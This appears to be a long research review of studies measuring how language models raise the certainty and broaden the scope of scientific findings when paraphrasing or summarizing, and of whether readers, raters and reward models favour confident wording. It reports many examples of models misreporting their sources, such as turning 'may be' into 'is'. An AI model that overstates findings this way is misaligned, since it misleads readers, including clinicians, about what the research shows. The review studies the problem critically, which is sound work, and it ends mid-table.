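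The judge is given the source and the retelling as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which. It reasons about the wording, then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. Because models can favour a text for its position, the judge repeats the comparison with the texts swapped. If it rates the retelling "clearly" more certain in one order and "slightly" more certain in the other, the weaker answer counts. If one answer favours the source and the other favours the retelling, the pair is scored as a tie. Such contradictions occurred in 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model and the task.

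Belem and colleagues first tested the approach on pairs whose intended difference in certainty was known. They had other models edit findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, and ran an early version of the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. It recognized 99 of the weakened findings and 91 of the strengthened ones. Among the pairs meant to be equal, it reported an increase in certainty in 9 and a decrease in 4.

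They then compared the judge with 129 human annotators, who each judged 20 pairs from a set of 240 on the same five-point scale. To take part, annotators had to choose the majority answer on at least four of five practice pairs. Even after this screening, agreement among them was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

To test the judge against such divided opinion, Belem and colleagues used the crowd's average answer as the standard. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how closely each annotator's ordering of the pairs matched the average of everyone else's. The average annotator scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47, so the judge's ordering is closer to the consensus than a typical person's, though the match is still only partial.

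### Results by model and task

Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty rose or fell.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, news style | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
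| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Belem and colleagues suggest that models do better on X-rays because they have no prior knowledge of the patient, whereas they may have seen similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar phrasing. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The prompt for paraphrasing findings told the model to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages it to replace "may" with something else. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction. It also lacked the simplification prompt's instruction to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, which may partly explain why most models shifted certainty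 less when simplifying.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific findings. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. In a typical case of raised certainty, a paper reported that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest at first, and Gemini changed "may be" to "is" in its paraphrase.

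A heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so some upward shifts are to be expected. To check for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

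In news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in 49.6% of rewrites and lowered it in about 25%. Larger Claude models shifted it less, and Opus 4.7 raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4, the full-sized version of the smallest model in the table, raised certainty in only 15.1% of rewrites and lowered it in 31%. A bias toward raising certainty is common among these models, but writing in news style doesn't require it.

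The news prompt raised certainty even after Belem and colleagues controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer, perhaps because cutting words often means cutting hedges. But even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in roughly half of their news versions.

When each model paraphrased its own output five times, scientific findings changed mostly in the first round, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and in 40% after five, while the share it made less certain hardly grew. In one sentence, small collections of fluid went from "could be" there to "may be present" to "are present". The X-ray sources contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings,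 so the models had more hedges to remove.

Longer texts are closer to what people usually ask models to summarize. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 full abstracts, certainty shifted in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source. The shifts were less frequent than in single sentences but more one-sided, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. These ratios are provisional because Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked this version of the judge against human judgments.

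### What low agreement means for the score

If two careful readers often disagree about which text sounds surer, a single verdict is weak evidence about a single answer. Averages over hundreds of pairs are more informative because random errors partly cancel. But errors don't cancel in the total number of shifts, because an error on an unchanged pair can only add one. Noise therefore inflates the overall rate of distortion. If the errors fall evenly in both directions, noise also makes a real upward bias look weaker than it is.

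The threshold for counting a shift matters even more. In news style, the five models shifted certainty in 44% to 75% of rewrites if "slightly" counts, but in only 4.3% to 15.6% if the judge has to answer "clearly". Under the stricter rule, four of the five still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8. The choice of threshold therefore affects the size of the bias much more than its direction. Quoting the 75% figure alone could mislead, because most of those shifts were slight.

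The comparison with people could also miss a consistent bias in the judge, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order in which the judge ranks the pairs. If the judge found every rewrite a little surer than people do, the order would barely change and the correlation would stay close to 0.47, but the rate of upward shifts would be too high. In the pairs meant to be equal, the judge reported 9 false increases and 4 false decreases, which is weak evidence of a small bias of this kind. Such a bias probably doesn't explain all the upward shifts. Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with a classifier that scores each text alone and was trained on the ratings by Wührl and colleagues. It found fewer shifts, but all five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it in news style.

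The choice of method can also change the human baseline. Wührl and colleagues' raters found a change in certainty in 60% of their SPICED pairs. The judge found one in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that Belem and colleagues took from the same dataset. The samples differ somewhat, since Wührl's team included tweets and dropped near-copies, but much of the gap probably comes from rating texts separately instead of side by side.

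By the judge's count, the models changed certainty two to three times as often as journalists did. Belem and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison, as the journalists had other goals and more context than one sentence. The selection also favoured the journalists, because their sentences were chosen after people had found them close to the paper in content, while the models' rewrites were not filtered this way.

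The safest way to test training with such a score is to compare two versions of one model on the same sources with the same judge, so that any constant bias in the judge affects both versions equally. Including some pairs that differ in wording but not in certainty would show how many false shifts to expect. Keeping all five answers would let readers apply their own threshold.

### News style and training

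Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites showed much higher distortion in news style. Belem and colleagues used the same model for both sets of rewrites and changed only the prompt, which for news style began "Imagine you are a New York Times journalist". The difference therefore measures how the model responds to a request for a particular style, and can't show what any stage of training did to it.

The wording of the rewrites suggests imitation. Claude and Gemini adopted openings such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and changed the level of certainty less. As Belem and colleagues suggest, models may have learned such conventions before any preference training.

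Preference training could still do harm by changing a model's register. If raters or readers reward answers that sound like journalism, training on their choices might make that style the model's default, and the extra certainty could come with it even when nobody asks for a news story. To test this, researchers would have to give the same model a plain request for a summary before and after such training.

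## Scoring how far a finding is generalized

"The coffee drinkers in the study had fewer strokes" describes only the nurses whom the researchers followed, while "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" is about coffee drinkers everywhere. Both sentences are worded with equal certainty and neither says that coffee is the cause, so the ladder of causal strength and a comparison of certainty would both fail to detect the change.

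In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Their method relies on three features of wording that a coder can spot without knowing the field.

### Three markers of a broader claim

The first marker is the generic, an unquantified claim about a whole category. Peters and Chin-Yee treat generics as present-tense claims. Generics allow exceptions without specifying how many. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples "Birds fly", which is true of most birds, and "Pit bulls attack children", which people accept even though few pit bulls do. "Coffee prevents strokes" could likewise mean that coffee protects nearly everyone who drinks it, or only a few.

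The second marker is the present tense. "Had fewer strokes" describes what happened to a sample, while "have fewer strokes" extends the result to people today. The third is a recommendation, such as "people over 50 should drink coffee", which makes sense only if the benefit extends to people outside the study. Researchers may have deliberately left out such advice because their evidence didn't support it.

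A text counts as *generalized* if its claims about results contain at least one of these markers, and as *restricted* otherwise.

| Sentence | Markers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "Among Danish nurses aged 50 to 70, coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes" | none | restricted |
| "Coffee prevented strokes" | none | restricted |
| "Most people who drink coffee have fewer strokes" | present tense | generalized |
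| "Danish nurses who drink coffee have fewer strokes" | generic, present tense | generalized |
| "The study suggests that coffee prevents strokes" | generic, present tense | generalized |
| "People over 50 should drink coffee" | recommendation | generalized |

The markers track grammar, which is only a rough guide to scope. "Danish nurses who drink coffee have fewer strokes" counts as generalized although it names the group studied, and "Coffee prevented strokes" counts as restricted although it names no group. Hedging does not change the code. A fuller coding would also record which details of people, place, dose and duration the retelling drops.

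### Coding a source and its summary

In each text, the coder checks claims about the study's own results, but not background, for the three markers. Peters and Chin-Yee call a generalized summary of a restricted source a *specific* overgeneralization. They also report an *overall* figure, the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. For example, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 3, for an overall figure of 45.

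In one of their real cases, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. In another case, the abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The present tense broadened the scope, and the verb "lowers" moved the claim from step 3 to step 7 on the causal ladder.

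Coding a whole text as either generalized or restricted can hide a change in how far a finding is generalized. The invented coffee article also says the association "may be because coffee protects against stroke", which is a hedged generic. If a coder treats this as a claim about results, the article already counts as generalized, so no retelling can count as broader, not even "coffee prevents strokes". If the coder treats it as a possible explanation, the article counts as restricted and the popular version overgeneralizes. Coders can avoid this problem by comparing each claim in the retelling with its counterpart in the source.

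Coders also need a firm rule for recommendations. In their examples, Peters and Chin-Yee treat an abstract's statement that its results were "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" as description, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "should be considered" as a recommendation. But Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in an earlier review of medical articles titled *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, counted statements that results "support" a treatment as generalized claims about practice. Either rule works if the coder applies it to both source and summary.

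### Results for ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and 100 from four multidisciplinary or behavioural science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Models produced 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. Two specialists coded the texts. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the other two (kappa was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Coders agreed far more on these markers than Belem's annotators did on which text sounded surer, probably because tense is easier to see than tone.

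The table shows the results for the medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary. (Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common in most models, and a less random sampling setting made them rarer.)

| Text | Share with a generalized conclusion | Compared with the abstracts' rate | Odds ratio from the study's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
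| Claude 2 | 19% | 0.95 times | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 1.6 times | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 2 times | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 2.3 times | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 2.5 times | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | 2.6 times | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 3.3 times | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 4.5 times | 39 |

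Peters and Chin-Yee describe the last row as a tendency that increased to "39 times", which is an odds ratio. Among the abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 were not, so the odds were 0.25. Among LLaMA 3.3's summaries, the odds were 89 to 11, or about 8.1, which is 32 times as high. The regression, which also accounted for differences between abstracts, prompts and settings, put the ratio at 39. LLaMA's summaries had generalized conclusions about four and a half times as often as the abstracts. The maximum possible increase was five times, because 20% of the abstracts were already generalized.

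Peters and Chin-Yee stress that most models broadened more abstracts than they narrowed, but 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions that could be broadened, and only 20 had generalized conclusions that could be narrowed. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 10% of the generalized ones, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% and narrowed 15%, so both were clearly biased toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, so it changed the scope of some abstracts but hardly favoured one direction.

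Of the other 100 abstracts, 88 were already generalized, which left only 12 restricted ones that a summary could broaden. Four older models also summarized these 100 abstracts, and 83 to 91 of each model's summaries were generalized. Nearly all of these models' net broadening therefore came from medicine. Twelve restricted abstracts are too few to show whether models treat the other sciences differently.

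In practice the score mostly measures tense. In all eight sets of results for the older models, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense. This makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations were rare. Under the simple prompt, each older model introduced recommendations in only 3 to 6 of 200 summaries.

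A point on the score can stand for barely any change or for one that could badly mislead a doctor. DeepSeek received a point for writing that bariatric surgery "is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated". LLaMA 3.3 received one for calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, when the original had reported only that two particular doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

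Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is mostly right within model families. The rate rose from 19% to 31% to 40% across three versions of Claude and from 51% to 89% between two versions of LLaMA, though it fell from 65% for ChatGPT-4o to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5. The conclusion doesn't hold across families, since four of the six newer models had lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

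The claim that Claude models showed no such tendency is also too strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output contained generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5, whose rate was only one percentage point higher, is listed among the six models that differed significantly, but its p value of 0.047 doesn't meet the study's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

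Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers, which would teach models to broaden findings. They note that ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less than most of the newer models, as they would expect of a model still in research preview. This is weak support, because companies usually do preference training before any public preview. This study, too, compared only finished products, so it can't test the explanation.

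### Comparison with expert-written summaries

Specialists had also summarized the 100 full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for clinicians. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

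This odds ratio also makes the difference sound larger than it is. In the 2024 review, 55% of *Journal Watch* summaries contained a generalized claim. If the rate was similar here, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 86% of the models' summaries did, or 1.6 times as many. The 4.85 is also an average, and the odds ratios for individual models ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, used through its API, to about 29 for DeepSeek.

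Retellings of this result already omit some of its limits. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, write that models' summaries are "nearly five times more likely than human-written ones to overgeneralize". They change the past tense to the present and mention neither the clinicians' digest nor the three systems. Utrecht University, where Peters works, made a different change in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were accurate. None of the three markers would detect the university's change.

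The comparison can't show that models generalize more than popular writers do. Experts write *Journal Watch* for other experts and have little reason to embellish a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university media offices and marketing departments have stronger incentives to do so and may overgeneralize more often. A fair test would compare models' summaries with press releases, news stories or health website articles about the same papers.

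The closest comparison of model and human summaries favours the models, but it rated factual accuracy rather than how far they generalized findings. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026) rated model-written scientific summaries of prostate cancer research as 88.9% faithful, against 61.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts. The human summaries came from a different collection and were written for a different audience. A summary could also get every fact right and still generalize a finding by changing "had fewer strokes" to "have fewer strokes".

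### When a broader claim is justified

Peters and Chin-Yee call generalization essential to scientific reasoning when the evidence supports it, and they accept that readers want to know what a result means for them now. Generics can also make a complicated finding easier to follow.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the score can't distinguish exaggeration from sensible inference if every step beyond the abstract's wording counts as an error. Abstracts are short and defensive, while discussion sections interpret findings and connect them with other work, and readers expect a summary to do some of that interpreting too. Grawitch therefore thinks the study tests fidelity to a text and shows little about whether models distort the evidence.

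Peters and Chin-Yee answer that a summary should be judged against its source. Someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text claims, so a broader claim misreports the text even if that claim is true. This seems right for the request they tested. The objection is stronger when a user asks what a study means for them. A model could then generalize while making clear which part is inference, for instance by saying that the researchers studied nurses but the result probably applies to other adults.

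The evidence is mixed on whether abstracts are the cautious part of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, the opposite of what Grawitch assumes. These ratings measured the strength of claims, though, not their scope. Peters and colleagues found a generalized claim somewhere in 53.5% of the medical articles they reviewed, whereas only 20% of the medical abstracts in the 2025 study had one. Full articles are longer and so have more room for such claims, but some of the summaries counted as overgeneralized may well have matched something the researchers wrote later in the article.

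That can't be the whole explanation, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the articles themselves, even with their discussion sections included.

### Generalization by scientists

The 2024 review covered 533 articles from the same four medical journals on prospective studies, which follow people forward in time. In 52.5% of the articles, researchers generalized beyond the national population they had studied. The articles that generalized did not have larger or more international samples. In 88% of the articles that generalized, the researchers neither named the country in their claims nor gave a reason to think that people elsewhere were similar. This can matter for patients. For example, Peters and colleagues cite evidence that clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, works less well in Pacific Islanders.

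Nationality is a crude test of whether a generalization is justified, since many treatments work the same way everywhere. The coders also recorded only the reasons that researchers stated, and some researchers may have left out reasons their readers already knew. But more than half of the articles that acknowledged limits to their generalizability still made generalized claims.

*Generalization bias in science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) proposes that scientists generalize automatically, often without noticing, and need a deliberate effort to hold back. The frequency of unsupported generalizations fits this idea, but differences between journals suggest that editorial rules matter too. Generalized claims appeared in 84% of articles in *The Lancet*, which asks authors for a "general interpretation" of their results, and in 19% of those in *JAMA*, which tells them to avoid overgeneralization.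 The journals also publish different kinds of studies, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

The review found little sign that broad claims attract more attention. Generalized articles had only slightly more citations overall, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and among the four journals the link was clear only in *NEJM*. Citations come from other researchers, so they don't measure clicks or ratings by the public.

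AI researchers also overgeneralize their findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts that evaluate AI systems generalize from particular models to "AI" as a whole, and reports that such claims have become more common. Models may have learned this habit from such writing.

### How readers and models interpret generics

A change of tense matters only if readers notice it, and Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Generics in science communication*. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They read 18 one-sentence conclusions, some written as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge. On five-point scales, they rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", how credible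 it was, and how likely they were to read more, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same sentences in 50 runs each.

Across all groups, including the models, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. The past tense made conclusions only 0.05 points more credible, while hedges made them 0.14 points less credible. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore makes a finding seem more widely applicable but no more credible.

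| Group | How widely generics apply, compared with laypeople's rating | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists from the relevant fields read generics more narrowly than laypeople do, so a researcher who writes one may not foresee how broadly the public will take it. When a conclusion changed from generic to past tense, psychologists lowered their rating of its reach by about half a point more than laypeople did, and laypeople still read past-tense findings as applying widely. This weakens the case for using tense as the main marker of overgeneralization, even though coders record the change in tense reliably.

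The models' ratings are harder to interpret. Fifty runs of one model show how consistent that model is and are not comparable to responses from fifty people. The ratings also don't predict what a model would write. At the end of the survey, participants chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. DeepSeek, which had interpreted generics most broadly, chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in only 2 of 50 runs. ChatGPT-5 chose it in 26, sometimes with the explanation that a hedge would dilute the message.

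Only 6% of the people who made a choice preferred that generic, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". They were judging how a finding should be reported, and might choose differently when reading a chatbot's answer. The 2025 study's scoring rules have a weakness here, because they count both wordings as generalized conclusions. A coder should record the two separately.

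### Tests of newer models

The models in the 2025 study were released from 2023 to early 2025, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came out later that year. No known study has applied the three markers to summaries by models released in 2026. Grawitch ran the study's prompts on the study's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the same generalizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this check is anecdotal because it covers only one article.

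The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who studied research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one program gathers supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (reflects the evidence) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. One conclusion that scored 4 was that a family of image-recognition models needs substantially fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, but the documents supported such advantages only in particular comparisons.

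On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates can't be compared with those from 2025, because the score combines scope with certainty and missing counterevidence, and is based on many documents per conclusion instead of one. The rates may also be too high, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high.

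An agent can also overstate a finding because it has not read about its limits. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, and Luna opened 19%. Singha Roy's team therefore gave both models the full text of the documents and had them write the reports again. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 23% for Luna, so most of the overstatement remained.

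## Checking whether readers, raters and reward models prefer the overstated version

The scores in the last three sections show that models often overstate findings, but they don't measure whether people prefer the overstated versions. If preference training is the cause, people must prefer retellings that claim too much, and reward models must learn that preference. Researchers can check both conditions without training a language model.

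### News coverage of exaggerated press releases

A journalist choosing which press releases to cover is a little like a rater choosing between answers. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) tested whether exaggeration helps a release get chosen. They scored 534 releases issued in 2011 by eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*, and checked whether each one led to at least one story in the UK national news.

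They also tested caveats, which are explicit warnings about what a study can't show, such as a reminder that people with more vitamin D may simply be healthier in general. Caveats are rare, so the team added the university releases from their 2014 paper, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 stories. The tests of exaggeration in the table use only the journal releases.

| Feature of the release | Covered, with the feature | Covered, without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
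|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated causal claim | 23 of 35 (66%) | 63 of 129 (49%) | +17 (−1 to +35) |
| Exaggerated advice | 19 of 56 (34%) | 101 of 191 (53%) | −19 (−34 to −5) |
| Caveat about cause | 39 of 62 (63%) | 171 of 366 (47%) | +16 (+3 to +29) |
| Caveat about advice | 14 of 29 (48%) | 89 of 159 (56%) | −8 (−28 to +12) |

Sumner and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence that exaggeration increases coverage or that caveats reduce it. The first half of that conclusion is weaker for causal claims, because releases with an exaggerated causal claim did get more coverage, and the interval only just includes zero. Sumner and colleagues also reported more coverage for university releases with exaggeration (57%) than without (50%). Combining the counts from both studies gives 60% (57 of 95) with exaggeration and 49% (124 of 251) without. A gap of that size could be due to chance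 or to a real advantage. The combined counts show no such advantage for exaggerated advice.

Press releases with a caveat about cause got more coverage, and 46% of the stories based on them also contained a caveat, compared with 10% of those based on other releases. But only about one release in seven had a caveat. Sumner's team warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if they became common, and that releases with caveats may differ in other ways that attract journalists.

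The randomized trial by Adams and colleagues, described earlier, avoids that last problem. Journalists covered 55% of the releases whose causal wording the researchers had set out to correct, and 55% of the rest. However, the press officers were already writing carefully, and main claims fitted the evidence in 91% of the first group and 82% of the second. Even if a badly fitting claim raised a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, this nine-point difference would change overall coverage by only about two points, which is too little for the trial to have detected.

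The same trial tested caveats somewhat better, because the two groups differed more. About 40% of the releases assigned a statement about causality contained one, against 17% of the others. Coverage was 53% for the first group and 56% for the second, a difference that chance could explain. This makes a very large penalty for caveats unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. When Adams and colleagues grouped releases by what they actually contained, those with such statements got more coverage (66% against 52%), but that comparison is not randomized.

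These studies suggest that research doesn't need to be distorted to get attention. Journalists covered about half of the cautious releases and often repeated the caveats. But the studies can't rule out a small advantage for exaggerated causal claims, and training can exploit advantages far too small for a study of a few hundred press releases to detect.

They also measure what journalists choose to cover rather than what readers click on. A journalist can pick up a cautious release and strengthen its claims. In the 2016 study, 26% of stories exaggerated a causal claim when the release had not.

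### What readers reward in simplified science

Markowitz tested readers directly in *From complexity to clarity*. The journal *PNAS* asks researchers to write a short "significance statement" for non-specialists. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers and the journal's instructions, and its statements used more common words and had better readability scores than the researchers' versions.

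In the first experiment, 274 Americans read some of these statements and rated the scientists behind them on seven-point scales. After reading GPT-4's versions, they rated the scientists as more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but slightly less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). In a second experiment, which used 20 pairs of statements instead of five, the advantages in credibility and trust shrank to less than a tenth of a point and were no longer statistically significant. But participants wrote better summaries after reading the GPT-4 version, according to two language models that graded the summaries.

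Readers may have been responding to plain words, but they may also have been responding to stronger claims. The instructions asked GPT-4 to explain why the research mattered and to avoid numbers and measurements unless necessary, which could easily remove the age range, the dose or the size of an effect. No expert checked whether the statements claimed more than the papers, and a reader can understand a statement without realizing that it goes too far. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a third version that is equally simple but keeps every limit on the claim.

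Hedges seem to reduce credibility a little, as the experiment by Peters and colleagues showed, but they don't necessarily reduce interest. Adams and colleagues cite a parallel study by Bott and colleagues in which caveats made researchers seem less confident without making readers less interested. Such findings suggest that people notice expressions of doubt but don't mind them much.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concerns the danger that people trust and act on confident answers that don't deserve it. Such reliance makes an overstated retelling more harmful, but it would push training toward overstatement only if people also chose the confident answer over a careful one.

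### What raters and voters choose

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay-like paper on why models assert things they don't know, states that raters penalize responses that admit uncertainty. If so, the bias begins with the people whose choices train the reward model. The claim is plausible because an answer that begins with an apology for not knowing is often a poor one. But raters who penalize such answers might not penalize a hedged claim like "coffee may prevent strokes".

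How people judge summaries seems to depend a lot on what they have to consider. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) collected summaries by people and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of their five collections of source texts was science news. Annotators, who didn't know which summaries came from models, rated each one from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them all by overall quality.

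The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Overall, annotators ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

Several earlier studies had found that people liked model summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues point out that some of those studies asked only for an overall preference, which lets smooth writing make up for missing or inaccurate content. This explanation is reasonable, though rating faithfulness separately may also have made the annotators care about it more when they ranked the summaries. Either way, this matters for training, where raters commonly give only an overall choice and may never consider an exaggeration they would notice if asked about it. These ratings can't show how much overstatement in particular affected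 the rankings, because faithfulness covers every kind of error.

Voters on question sites seem to favor different qualities again. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of real and model-written answers is described in the first section, scored each answer for logic, emotion and expression. Of their questions, the 334 objective ones are most like questions about research. The table gives rank correlations between each score and the answer's popularity. For answers written by the model DeepSeek, popularity means the level it was told to aim for.

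| Quality of the answer | Correlation with real votes | Correlation with the popularity DeepSeek aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (claims, evidence, explanation) | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Emotion (feelings, shared values) | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Expression (readability, framing, quotable lines) | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Expression correlated more strongly with real votes than emotion did, here and in every other group of questions. All the correlations with real votes are weak, and votes also depend on who wrote an answer and when. But the pattern suggests two ways a model might come to overstate the coffee study. If it learned from votes, it might write a memorable line such as "Your morning cup is a shield against stroke", which leaves out the nurses and the word "may". If it relied on its own predictions of what is popular, it might add an explanation of how coffee protects the arteries, although the study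 offered no evidence of that.

Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility, because they measured popularity and style, not overstatement. Their logic score also rises both when an answer explains causes and when it qualifies a claim or considers other views. Its slightly negative correlation with votes therefore can't show whether voters disliked qualifications, long explanations or something else.

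Raters showed no clear preference for the extra explanation. The same team had models rewrite their answers with less explicit reasoning but the same position and facts. Annotators preferred the rewritten answers to real ones in 67% of pairs, and the original model answers to real ones in 60%. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the rewriting may not have helped, but there is no sign that it made annotators like the answers less.

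### Reward models' penalty for uncertainty

The evidence is much clearer for reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of which ranked among the best publicly available. They took questions with known answers from four collections covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and wrote each answer in two ways. One version put "The answer is" before the answer, and the other put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

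A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. To measure how far the models departed from this order, Fein's team first counted how often each model scored a plain correct answer above a plain wrong one. They then added the hedge to the correct answer only and counted again.

| Reward model | Average fall in accuracy after hedging the correct answer (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one, general-knowledge questions |
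|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 9.4 | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 56% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 57% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% |

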